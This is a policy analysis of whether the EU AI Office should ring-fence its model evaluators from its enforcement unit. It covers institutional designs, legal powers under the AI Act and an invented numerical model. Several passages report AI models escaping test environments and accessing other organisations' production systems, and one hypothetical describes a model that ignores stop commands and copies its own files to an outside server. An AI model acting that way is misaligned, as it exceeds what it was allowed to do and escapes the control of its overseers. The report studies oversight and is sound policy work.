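| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | Moderate: a different department of the Commission | Little: analysis flows to the enforcers | Moderate: the centre advises and the enforcers act |

### What a single directorate could copy

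Most of the ECB's rules on handling information don't require a separate legal body. A directorate could decide which unit owns a document, require staff to give reasons when they request access, record the response and set stricter conditions for some material. It could also adopt an emergency rule that lifts the information barrier for a limited time. The main burden would be staff time, which matters more in an office of about 145 people than at the ECB.

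Separate reporting lines are also possible, but they would be weaker inside a directorate. The ECB can separate substantive from administrative reporting because it has a Supervisory Board as well as an Executive Board. A directorate has one director, who would both manage the two units and settle disputes between them. Even the ECB's partial separation would require someone outside the director's chain of command to take one of those roles.

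Following the algorithmic centre's model would require a second department but no new legal entity. The Commission could place evaluators in one department and enforcers in another under its existing power to organise its services. Evaluators and enforcers would then have different managers, but this would not restrict what evaluators tell enforcers.

Other features depend on legislation. The 2013 regulation sets the membership of the ECB's Supervisory Board, protects its Chair from dismissal and fixes the deadline for objections. It also requires the ECB to publish its separation rules and report on them, so the ECB's management cannot abolish the separation when it becomes inconvenient. A directorate could publish similar rules voluntarily, but it could not make itself legally accountable to Parliament in the same way.

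Protecting accident records also requires a statute, because an internal instruction cannot bind a prosecutor or a court. The food authority is independent because it is a separate body with its tasks set out in law. A directorate could copy its openness by publishing technical assessments before anyone decides how to respond, as long as it removed trade secrets and dangerous details. Publication would make it harder for managers to alter or suppress a finding, but it would not reassure a company that fears a fine for what the finding reveals.

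## Proposals and designs for a ring-fenced evaluation function

In the autumn of 2026, three EU governments called for independent evaluation of the most advanced AI models, and researchers had already made similar calls. Most of these governments and researchers want evaluators who do not depend on AI companies. In the published accounts of their proposals, nobody asks for a barrier between evaluators and the officials who prepare fines. There are still serious arguments for such a barrier, and the Commission could set one up in several ways.

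### Three meanings of "independent"

An evaluator can be independent of the companies whose models she tests, of politicians, or of enforcers. Each kind of independence needs different rules.

Evaluators depend on AI companies mostly for money and careers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that many organisations that assess AI models are small and can come to rely on fees from the companies they assess. Their staff may have come from an AI company and still hold shares in it, or may hope to work for one later. The paper cites research on financial auditing, where similar incentives biased findings in management's favour. It also cites Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Public funding, declarations of interest and waiting periods between jobs reduce this dependence.

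Evaluators may also face political pressure. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that the United States treats European technology rules as a trade issue, so a commissioner might prefer a mild test result during trade talks with Washington. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected to an American plan under which industry executives would help design the vetting of new models and intelligence officials might oversee it. Evaluators have some protection if they serve fixed terms, take no instructions on their findings and publish their results.

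Independence from enforcers concerns what happens to a result after the test. An evaluator who has no ties to industry and faces no political interference may still send all her findings to the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2). Only an information barrier would prevent that, but it would not stop evaluators from holding shares in AI companies or protect them from political pressure. The same commissioner would still be responsible for staff on both sides of the barrier.

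### What governments have asked for

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST). Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the team on 1 December in remarks reported by the Hungarian news site 444. EU experts would take part while companies develop and test their models. They would assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous.

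Hungary wants these evaluators to be vetted beforehand and to hold security clearance, according to the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, which relayed a Politico report. It also wants a network of national contact points for when a provider loses control of a model. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* adds that companies would have to accept the evaluators, which fits Tanács's remark that voluntary commitments are not enough.

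In Hungary's proposal, "independent" means independent of the companies. The plan would combine evaluation with enforcement rather than separate them, because the people who assess a model could also halt it. A company engineer who told a member of FAST about a worrying test would be telling someone who could stop her project. It is unclear whether FAST would belong to the AI Office and who would sign an order to stop.

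Shortly before EU leaders met in November, Finland and Estonia wrote a joint letter asking for EU arrangements to deal with serious AI incidents and for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks. They also called for investment in European frontier models as a basis for Europe's influence over AI, so "independent" most likely means that Europe should not have to rely on foreign companies and governments to find out what a model can do. ENISA's long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos was a recent example of this reliance. The two governments were concerned about access to models, and nothing reported from their letter covers what evaluators may tell A2.

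EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* notice said the meeting was for open discussion and strategic reflection, so the leaders were unlikely to decide to create an evaluation body. European Council president António Costa said afterwards that public trust in AI required clear oversight, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The leaders agreed to discuss AI again at Alden Biesen on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

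When the EU's digital ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December, several called for an international agreement, while Poland's minister stressed investment and Germany's stressed the need to catch up with the leading developers, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The Commission and leaders of more than 30 countries have also signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which concerns cooperation between countries on overseeing powerful AI, ERR News' *Estonian PM* reported. Neither the ministers nor the leaders are known to have decided anything about who should evaluate models for the EU.

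### What researchers have asked for

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the AI Office and its British counterpart, uses "separation" to refer to work the two institutions should do independently of each other. It sorts their tasks into those they should do jointly, those they should coordinate, those on which they should only share information, and those they should keep separate. The last group includes evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model, so the brief recommends that the two institutions sometimes test alone. It does not discuss a division between A3 and A2, and even names A2 as the possible EU partner for joint risk monitoring.

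Still, Thurnherr and colleagues note that the UK institute handles companies' proprietary information, whereas the AI Office is a regulator. A company may well hesitate to give a regulator what it would give a research body, which is the main reason to want a barrier between evaluation and enforcement.

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) focuses more on the standards that evaluators apply. She argues that access to models is necessary, but that additional experts will still judge them by criteria that providers have largely set. She proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development that require a value judgement, such as when to stop testing. Providers would have to explain their choice at each point. These explanations would make evaluators less dependent on companies' definitions, and enforcers could use them too.

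*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) proposes bringing evaluation and enforcement together. The plan would combine British technical capacity with the EU's legal powers and give the AI Office's experts a direct channel to the Commission's political leadership.

| Proposal | Independence from companies | Independence from political direction | Independence from enforcers |
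|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Yes, with compulsory access | Unclear | No: the evaluators could stop development |
| Finland and Estonia | Yes, most likely | From foreign governments, by implication | Not mentioned in published accounts |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Yes | Not the main concern | Not the main concern |
| Martino Lena | Yes, through standards the Office controls | Not the main concern | No: the Office would use the explanations |
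| Farrell | Yes | No: closer contact with political leaders | No: evaluation backed by enforcement |

Two earlier proposals fit the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's requests about outside experts all concerned ties to AI companies, and CEPS wanted the Office to be able to test offensive cyber capabilities in-house.

### The UK institute: fast tests, no enforcement

The UK's AI Security Institute is the obvious example of an evaluator without enforcement powers. Farrell recounts that the institute published the results of extensive cyber tests within six days of Anthropic announcing Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was the first model to complete on its own all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Two days after publication, the British government sent business leaders an open letter with recommendations.

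It could not impose any conditions on Anthropic, however. Farrell criticises the British approach for relying entirely on the goodwill of AI companies, while the EU has legal powers over models intended for its market. He would also like the EU to require authorisation before a company releases a model with systemic risk. If it did, test results would help determine whether a company could sell its product, so a strict barrier between evaluators and regulators would hardly be workable.

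The institute's speed is weak evidence for separating evaluation from enforcement. Farrell attributes it to administrative decisions. The government counted technical salaries as research investment, which allowed it to offer double the normal civil-service pay, and it introduced a faster approval procedure for recruitment. The AI Office could ask for similar arrangements without separating its evaluators from its enforcers. The institute also had a head start. By March 2025 it had evaluated 16 models, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, while the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation.

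The absence of fines does not guarantee access either. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, even though the institute could not have punished the company for anything the tests revealed. Anthropic may have had commercial or political reasons that separating evaluation from enforcement inside a European directorate would not affect.

### The case for a barrier

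The main argument for a barrier between A3 and A2 is that it would let engineers speak more candidly. The Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, but only if it has asked the right question. Engineers often know things that outsiders would not think to ask about, such as a safeguard they do not trust or an odd test result that never recurred. If anything they tell A3 may reach A2, the company's lawyers will probably want to approve it first. With a barrier, engineers could discuss a half-understood problem with A3 before anyone had to decide whether it was a breach.

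The incomplete incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic offer some support for this. Companies have an incentive to report narrowly to an office that can fine them, although these two may also have had little to add or doubted that the Act covered the incidents.

How candid a barrier would make companies depends on its exceptions. The most alarming findings would have to reach the enforcers anyway, because the Commission could not otherwise use Article 93 to have a systemic risk reduced. A company would therefore have the least protection for the findings it most feared disclosing. The barrier would mainly encourage companies to disclose weaknesses that are worth fixing but would not justify a case on their own. These may be a large share of what A3 needs to know, since serious failures often start as minor ones.

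A barrier might also make the tests more credible. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is prudent for a safety warning, because overestimating a dangerous ability is better than missing one. In a case about a fine, the same scoring would treat tasks the model never did as evidence against the company.

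An evaluator who knows that A2 is preparing a case may choose her assumptions with the case in mind. She might favour the Commission's accusation, or worry so much about the company's lawyers that she stops giving clear warnings. Evaluators separate from the case team have less reason to do either. The Office could get part of this benefit more easily by publishing its test methods before using them on a particular company.

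The last argument for separation is that it is fairer to the accused company. Officials who have spent months building a case tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and if they also choose the tests, they may never run the one that would clear the company. Separate evaluators are more likely to run that test, but the result must reach the case file, or the separation will harm the company.

### The case against

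The EU has few people who can do this work. A3 has about 40, and it competes for staff with much richer employers. Transformer reported that the Office's job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Farrell adds that the Office's technology specialists work on contracts renewed annually for up to six years. Even the better-paid British evaluators leave. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, said in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that several of his contacts in the UK government had suddenly resigned for jobs at OpenAI.

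A barrier would worsen the shortage, because A2 would need its own engineers to understand and question A3's reports. Five engineers would equal about an eighth of A3's current staff. If they came from A3, the EU would have fewer people testing models and no more expertise overall.

Safety tests also influence companies largely because enforcement can follow. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight. If evaluators cannot pass on a worrying result, the company may still fix the problem, but it can also postpone the work until after the next release. Companies have more reason to follow A3's advice when A2 can take enforcement action, even if nobody mentions a fine.

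Separating the units could also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. If A3 found in March that a model's safeguards did not work, and attackers used the model in May while the report was still awaiting release to A2, the evaluators could say they had written their report. A2 could say it had never seen the report, and the official in charge of releasing it could say it had not met the criteria. At present one director is responsible for both units and cannot shift the blame in this way. Deadlines and written reasons would show where a report had been held up, but only after the damage was done.

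These objections rule out a complete barrier. They are weaker against a partial one that protects raw data and informal conversations but lets conclusions through. Whether a partial barrier's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks depends on how much more it would lead companies to tell A3. There is little evidence on this, and the best way for the Office to get more would be to try a limited version first.

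### Four ways to build it

Any ring-fenced function needs staff, a place to keep its data and an information gateway, which is a rule setting out what information may pass between it and enforcement, when, and who decides. Four designs range from a new instruction on shared folders to a new EU agency.

| Design | Staff | Data custody | Gateway | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access within A3 | A group of A3 evaluators who stay off case teams | A3, in storage closed to A2 and to A3 colleagues on cases | The head of A3 releases a written report | Internal instruction |
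| Separate unit | Most of A3's testers; a few engineers for A2 | The new unit, with a record of every access | A named official outside both units decides, within deadlines | Amendment of the 2024 decision; an implementing act for more durable rules |
| Evaluation at ENISA, the Joint Research Centre or a new agency | The host body's own experts, plus transfers from A3 | The host body | Legislation for ENISA or an agency; an agreement between departments for the research centre | Amendment of the AI Act for ENISA or an agency, with a change to ENISA's mandate or a founding law; reorganisation for the research centre |
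| Evaluators inside companies | Security-cleared experts posted to each company | Mostly the company; only reports leave | Evaluators report when listed events occur | None with the company's consent; amendment of the AI Act to compel it |

#### Restricted access within A3

The simplest design keeps the existing units. A3 would assign some evaluators to exploratory tests and technical talks, and others to case teams with A2's lawyers. Test logs, draft analyses and notes of conversations with a provider's engineers would go into storage that only the first group could open. If an evaluator found signs of a breach, she would report in writing what she had tested, what she had found and how certain she was. The head of A3 would decide whether to send the report to A2.

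Management could introduce this separation within weeks at little cost. It would have to drop the idea in its 2026 recruitment notice that one person may both test models and investigate possible infringements, at least for the same provider.

The obvious weakness is that the head of the unit would supervise both evaluation and enforcement staff and control the only route for information out of the ring-fence. Matthieu Delescluse, who holds the post, has publicly described fines as a step the Commission can take after talks with providers. A company could reasonably doubt that he would disregard an awkward conversation once a case began. In such a small unit, colleagues will also hear a good deal without opening a restricted folder. This design would suit a trial better than a lasting promise to companies.

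#### A separate unit with its own reporting line

A more ambitious version would move the evaluators from A3 into a new unit. They would answer to the Office's director on administrative matters but to a senior official elsewhere in DG CONNECT on their findings, so that the director could not get everything they found just by asking. The lead scientific adviser could review the quality of their reports but should not be the only person they report to, because he also works inside the Office.

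What remained of A3 would advise A2 and work on cases. The gateway between the new unit and those enforcers would need different rules for different findings:

- If the public is in immediate danger, the report goes to A2 and the director at once.
- If there is a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the conclusion and the reasons for it pass within a few days, so that the Commission can use Article 93.
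- If there are signs of some other breach, the gateway official decides within ten working days and records the reasons.
- Once proceedings are open, all relevant results pass, including those that favour the provider.
- Raw logs and informal remarks stay with the evaluators unless a case or a provider's defence depends on them.

Unlike staff under the ECB's rules, evaluators should be able to send a report to the gateway without a request from the other side.

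Formal evaluations complicate the design. The Commission may order one to check a provider's compliance, and those results have to go to A2. If the new unit ran both compliance checks and exploratory safety tests, a provider's engineers would need to know which one they were dealing with. The unit could tell them in writing at the outset, or outside experts could do the compliance checks.

This design would give companies the most credible assurance of any that the Commission could introduce without Parliament and the Council, particularly if the Commission published the gateway rules. It would also cost more than a new folder structure, because A2 would need its own engineers and someone would have to run the gateway and keep the records.

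#### Evaluation at another body

ENISA is already outside the Commission, and it has political support for such a role. Clubic reported that in May 2026, 30 members of the European Parliament from six groups asked for ENISA to receive access to Mythos-type models. But its expertise is in cybersecurity, which is only one of the areas of systemic risk under the AI Act. The EU would have to amend the AI Act, and most likely ENISA's own mandate, to give it the power to demand models.

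A transfer to the Joint Research Centre would be easier because it would need no legislation. But the evaluators would still work for the Commission, so the gateway would be only an agreement between two departments, which the Commission could change at any time.

A new agency would allow the clearest rules. Its founding law could protect its head from dismissal, forbid instructions on findings and list the results it must send to the AI Office. This could make it more independent of both politicians and enforcers. But Parliament and the Council would need to agree on the law, which would probably take years, and the agency would then have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as A3.

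The separate EU evaluation capacity that the Commission plans for 2027 is a more immediate opportunity. If the Commission wants companies to speak freely to it, it should write a gateway before the first company hands over a model, because later assurances would not cover what the enforcers had already seen.

#### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators would see a model while its developers can still change it easily. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September 2026 to accepting outside evaluators of this kind. Tanács has compared Hungary's plan to Amodei's later proposals, but Hungary wants governments to make such arrangements binding.

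Whether these evaluators would be ring-fenced depends on their powers. If they could stop development, as Hungary proposes, companies would treat them as enforcers from the first day. Ring-fenced evaluators would lack that power and would report to Brussels only about events on an agreed list, such as a loss of control, a dangerous new capability or the removal of an important safeguard. They would share their other findings only with the company.

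Keeping the data on the company's premises would protect trade secrets but would let the company observe the tests and influence what the evaluators could take away. Embedded evaluators would need the same protection from logging as evaluators in formal evaluations, and a secure way to send reports that the company could not edit or delay.

This design moves evaluators further from A2, but they would also spend months at the companies among people who might later offer them a job. Koivula and Tlaie list later employment at an assessed company among the threats to an assessor's judgement, and daily contact would increase that threat. Rotation between companies and a waiting period before joining one would help, though both would make recruitment harder, as would security clearance.

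A company can already agree to all this by contract, but compelling it would most likely require amending the AI Act. Farrell reads the Act as applying from the earliest stage of training if the company plans to sell the model in the EU, but a Commission official has said that the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is still in testing. Article 93 concerns models on the market and contains no power to halt development. Even an amended Act would have limited reach over laboratories in the United States. The EU could bar a company from selling its model in Europe unless it admitted the evaluators, but it could not send them into a Californian office against the company's will.

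## What the Office could still do with what evaluators learn

An invented case helps compare the present arrangement with the four ring-fenced designs. In February, a company releases an advanced AI model in the EU. In March, an engineer in the AI Safety unit (A3) tests it during a technical dialogue, using access the company gave voluntarily. She finds that the model can break into a well-defended corporate network and steal data without human help, although the company's report on the model says it would need an expert's guidance. When she mentions this on a call, a company engineer says that an internal test in January had suggested the same. The company never reported that test to the Office.

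A3 now has a test result that suggests the model is dangerous, and a remark that suggests the company breached the Act. The test result alone doesn't establish a breach, because the Act does not forbid a model to be good at hacking. It requires the provider to assess and reduce the risk, and to document its evaluations. The Commission would need the January report to establish that the company knew of the capability and left it out.

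### The finding under the present arrangement

The engineer could share both the result and the remark that same day with a colleague in the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) who was working on the case. The Commission could then specifically request the January report under Article 91.

Making the company add a safeguard would take longer, even without a barrier. Article 93 lets the Office require one only on the basis of a formal evaluation. The March test was informal, so the Office would have to consult the AI Board and repeat the test. The repeat might take only days because the engineer knows what to look for, but consulting the Board could easily take longer.

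Oddly, Article 93 in the European Commission's consolidated text does not mention a formal evaluation as a condition for the harsher step of asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Any request must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a recall would be hard to defend if a new filter could solve the problem. But the possibility of a recall gives the provider a reason to offer a safeguard during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could apparently make that offer binding without a formal evaluation.

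Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective measures to outnumber major penalties in the first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

Interim measures could come sooner than a request for a safeguard, because under Article 5 of the European Commission's implementing regulation they require urgency and a prima facie infringement, but no formal evaluation. The test result would help show urgency. The remark alone is weak evidence of an infringement, so the Commission would probably want the January report first.

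The company could also challenge the power to order interim measures. The implementing regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, and neither mentions keeping a model off the market before proceedings open. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to request a withdrawal. But Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the company might risk waiting for a court to rule.

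Model providers have the right to know the exact grounds for any measure the Commission takes against them, so the Commission cannot base a measure on a finding that it is unwilling to show the company. Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers this right and the other procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Unless the matter is urgent, providers also get at least ten working days to comment on a measure beforehand.

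Events in the summer of 2026 are a partial example of informal information leading to formal steps. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Office later sent formal requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Companies must report serious incidents anyway, so not everything they said in July was voluntary.

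### The same finding under the four designs

The table assumes that the engineer makes the same discovery in each design, and that her test is not a formal evaluation.

| Arrangement | Which officials know on day one | What A2 may learn | Measures that can follow | What the Commission must obtain formally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | A3, and A2 if A3 tells it | Everything, at once | Interim measures with evidence of a breach; a requested safeguard after a formal evaluation | A repeat of the test; the January report |
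| Restricted access within A3 | The protected group, and the head of A3 once she reports | A written report, if the head of A3 releases it | The same, after release | The same, but A2 may not know about the January report |
| Separate unit | The new unit | The conclusion within days; signs of a breach after up to ten working days, if the gateway official agrees | A requested safeguard after a formal evaluation; interim measures once the signs of a breach have passed | A repeat of the test; the January report |
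| ENISA, the Joint Research Centre or a new agency | The host body | Whatever the law or an agreement between departments allows | The same, but only after the host body reports | Access to the model, a repeat of the test and the January report |
| Evaluators inside companies | The embedded evaluators | A short report, if the capability is on the agreed list | The same, after the report | Access to the model, the test logs and the January report |

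With a separate unit, the gateway would split the finding in two. The report of the danger would reach A2 within days, but the remark about January could wait two weeks for a decision. Interim measures, the fastest option, require evidence of both urgency and a breach, and A2 would have evidence only of urgency. The gateway rules should therefore let signs of a related breach pass together with any report of serious danger.

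Under the design that restricts access within A3, Matthieu Delescluse would decide how much to release. He might reasonably send A2 the conclusion without the remark, to protect the engineer who made it. A2 would then know that the model was dangerous but not that the company had probably known since January.

If the finding came from ENISA or a new agency, the Commission could save time by appointing the same testers as independent experts for the formal evaluation, provided they met the criteria. Legislators could also amend Article 93 so that an agency's report counted as an evaluation. Otherwise the EU would pay two groups of specialists to establish the same fact.

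Embedded evaluators could help the company start fixing the model that afternoon, which might protect the public sooner than any other arrangement. But the logs would be on the company's premises, and by the time the Commission tested the model, it might no longer behave as it had in March.

### A gateway that opens too late

The threshold for starting a formal evaluation should be lower than the threshold for requesting a safeguard. A gateway could copy the threshold in Article 93 and release a finding only when it raised "serious and substantiated concern". But the evaluation itself substantiates the concern, so if A2 had to help start it, A2 would be waiting for proof from an evaluation that had not begun.

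Even a sensible reporting threshold can miss a risk that appears only when results are combined. One evaluator may find that a model sometimes ignores a stop command, and another that it can copy its own files to an outside server. Neither result alone might justify a report, but together they would suggest a risk of losing control of the model. Someone on the evaluators' side therefore has to review results from different tests together and be free to report the combination.

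The official who runs the gateway would also have an incentive to hold findings back, because the company's lawyers will complain within days if he releases too much, but nobody may notice what he withholds unless something goes wrong. Automatic release would partly correct this. A report would go to A2 after ten working days unless the official had refused in writing, and the refusal would make him responsible for the decision.

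### Enforcers who do not know what to ask for

A request under Article 91 must specify the information the Commission requires. If A2 has the remark, it can ask for a particular report from January. Otherwise, it might ask for every evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities and receive thousands of pages, or be told that the January test was an experiment and did not count as an evaluation.

Some questions would fail to uncover incidents even if the company answered honestly. After the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had accessed other organisations' production systems, according to Hardwareluxx. If an enforcer had asked about such incidents a month earlier, Anthropic might truthfully have answered that it knew of none. Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that companies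 are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, ECO reported. A better request would have told the company to search its logs for connections outside the test environment, but writing it would have required someone who knew how such tests go wrong.

Informal knowledge also helps the Commission decide whom to question. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said the first requests in August did not go to every provider because the Commission had already had close dialogue with some. The officials who chose the recipients must have known something about those talks. With a strict barrier, A2 would have had to question every provider or choose without that knowledge.

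A2 has other sources, including the Office's channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on a model. Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions anonymously, as Help Net Security explains, so one could tell A2 about the January test. A firm that only sends queries to the finished model would be unlikely to discover the test.

Evaluators could make up for some of the loss by writing detailed questions for A2 in advance. The questions would apply to all providers, and the evaluators would revise them once a year using published research and past incidents. They would be better than questions lawyers could write alone, but they would cover only problems that somebody had already imagined.

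### The delay of collecting evidence twice

The barrier would add delay to a process that is already slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July, but the Commission did not ask specific questions about their incidents until 6 November, more than three months later. It may have wanted to read the replies to its general requests first. Still, it took that long with no known barrier between the people who received the briefings and the people who wrote the questions.

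Meanwhile, if the company updates the model in April, a formal evaluation in May may find a weaker capability or none at all. The update is good for the public, but it makes a past breach harder to establish. A3's logs from March might be the only independent record of what the earlier version could do.

The evaluators could reduce this problem on the first day by asking the company to keep a copy of the tested version. They could also give the gateway official a sealed, dated copy of their logs, which A2 could open only if the Commission began a case. Neither step would reveal anything to A2 before the gateway official allowed it.

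### Disputes over what prompted a request

If the gateway kept the remark from A2 and A2 still asked in May for internal tests from January, the company would suspect a leak. A2 might have chosen January because the model came out in February and companies usually test shortly before a release, but it would be hard to prove that nobody had mentioned the remark informally.

American courts have dealt with a harsher version of this problem. If prosecutors charge a witness who was compelled to testify under immunity, they must prove that their evidence came from a source independent of that testimony. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide, because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The prosecutors had tried to avoid his testimony, but much of it was televised.

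EU law restricts the Commission less, allowing it to open a new inquiry to check something it learned by chance. But if the Commission published a rule that A2 would not use what companies had volunteered to evaluators, a company could invoke the rule in court. Requests for access to the model would be more contentious than requests for documents. A request for information must state its purpose, but a request for access under the European Commission's text of Article 92 must also give reasons. If the real reason was a protected finding, A2 would have to disclose it or give a different reason that might not withstand questioning.

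It would help if A2 filed each question with its date and source before any finding passed the gateway. The rule should protect only what the company said, so that A2 could still use the January report if it obtained the report elsewhere. Otherwise a company that expected an investigation could tell the evaluators about every weakness it knew of and then claim that any later question drew on protected knowledge.

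### Results that would clear the provider

Some protected findings will help the company. In a hypothetical variation on the case, another evaluator tested the model's cyber safeguards in February and found that they blocked 97 of 100 attacks. A2 knows only about the engineer's successful intrusion in March and accuses the company of having no effective safeguards. The Commission must examine every relevant fact before imposing a fine, but A2 cannot examine the February result because it does not know about it.

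The rule that all relevant results pass once proceedings are open would apply too late for some decisions. The Commission can order interim measures or request a withdrawal before it opens proceedings, and long before the company may see the file. The company could therefore lose months of European sales while the February result stayed with the evaluators. Favourable results should pass as soon as A2 starts preparing any measure against the company.

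The evaluators also have to know what A2 is alleging, because they cannot tell that a test from February is relevant unless they know the case is about safeguards. A2 would therefore have to send them a summary of its accusation before it finished drafting, so information would have to cross the barrier in both directions.

The result could stay hidden from the provider even after it reached A2, because an evaluator's note might count as an internal document that the provider has no right to see. The Office could avoid this by giving the provider's outside advisers a list of every test on the model, with dates and subjects. The advisers could then ask about the February test even if A2 had overlooked it.

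### A simple model with invented numbers

A barrier may lead companies to tell evaluators more, but it may also leave the Commission slower to act on what they learn. A small model can show how these two effects compare. Its inputs are:

- c, the share of relevant facts that the Commission can obtain by compulsion
- s, the share of the remaining facts that companies give voluntarily
- a, the share of known facts on which the Commission acts in time.

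All the numbers are invented. Half of the relevant facts can be obtained by compulsion (c = 0.5). Voluntary disclosure of the rest rises from 40% without a barrier (s₀) to 70% with one (s₁). Timely action falls from 90% without a barrier (a₀) to 60% for information behind one (a₁). In the last column, a₁ is 50%. Each result is the share of all relevant facts on which the Commission acts in time.

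| Arrangement | Formula | Result if a₁ = 0.6 | Result if a₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | (c + (1 − c)s₀)a₀ | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Barrier around all evaluation | (c + (1 − c)s₁)a₁ | 0.51 | 0.425 |
| Barrier around voluntary information only | c·a₀ + (1 − c)s₁a₁ | 0.66 | 0.625 |

The Office as a whole knows 70% of the relevant facts without a barrier and 85% with either barrier. A barrier around all evaluation still leads to less action than no barrier, because it also slows the use of facts that companies had to hand over anyway. With these values, a₁ would have to be at least about 0.74 for such a barrier to do as well as none.

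A barrier around voluntary information alone avoids that loss, since compelled facts reach A2 as quickly as before. It does as well as no barrier when s₁a₁ = s₀a₀, because the term for compelled facts, c·a₀, appears in both formulas and cancels out. Here s₀a₀ is 0.36, so to match that with s₁ at 0.7, the Commission would have to act in time on at least 51% of what it learned behind the barrier. The barrier helps slightly at 60% and does slight harm at 50%.

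The share of facts the Commission could compel affects how much the choice matters, but not which side of this break-even point the Office is on. If the Commission could compel nearly everything, a barrier around voluntary information would hardly change the result.

### What the model omits

In the model, compulsion works equally well with and without a barrier. But informal remarks help A2 ask for the right documents, so a barrier around them may also reduce c. If c fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the third arrangement while a₁ stayed at 0.6, the result would drop from 0.66 to 0.612, below the 0.63 without a barrier. The advantage disappears once c falls below about 0.44.

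The model also gives every fact equal weight. A gateway that quickly released the few most dangerous findings and held back many minor ones might score poorly in the table but protect the public well. The model leaves out a company's own repairs, although they would be one of the main benefits of frank conversations with A3.

It also doesn't account for facts that evaluators discover themselves. In the example, the company volunteered access to the model, but nobody there told the engineer what she would find. Such discoveries may be the main reason to have evaluators, and it is unclear whether a barrier around voluntary information should cover them. A company might be more willing to give access if the barrier covered them. The simplest compromise would protect what the company's staff say and write, but let evaluators share their own results with enforcement staff.

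Nobody has published measurements of these shares. Companies do volunteer some access without any barrier. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber before the Commission gained its powers. But the Commission could not fine model providers at the time, so the offer is weak evidence of how open companies will be now. During a trial, the Office could count the weaknesses companies reported without a request and measure how long A2 took to act on each.

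### Too few people for two teams

The two units have only about 70 people, so a barrier would also take time away from testing. Testers would have to write reports for A2, advise A2 on how to read them and repeat informal tests as formal ones. Each repeated test would delay a first test of another model.

The Office could save some effort by covering fewer companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and should not wait for a major incident before acting on biological risks or loss of control. A barrier would be much easier to manage for perhaps five companies than for every provider. But those companies would probably produce the most complicated findings, and the same few engineers would have to understand all of them.

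### The doubt over testing before release

The example concerns a model already on the market. If the engineer had found the same capability in an unreleased model, the Commission might have had no power to act, even if A3 and A2 shared information freely. Article 2(8) of the Act, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. According to Recital 25, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes testing for a future product.

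This exclusion became a practical problem after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they broke out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times found enforcement unclear in the case of the breach. The Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that an escape affecting the EU market brings a model under the Act. That view is hard to find in the text, since damaging a company in Europe is not the same as placing a model on the market there.

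The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx also notes. But the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, because OpenAI was running its tests inside a closed environment and did not intend its models to attack another company.

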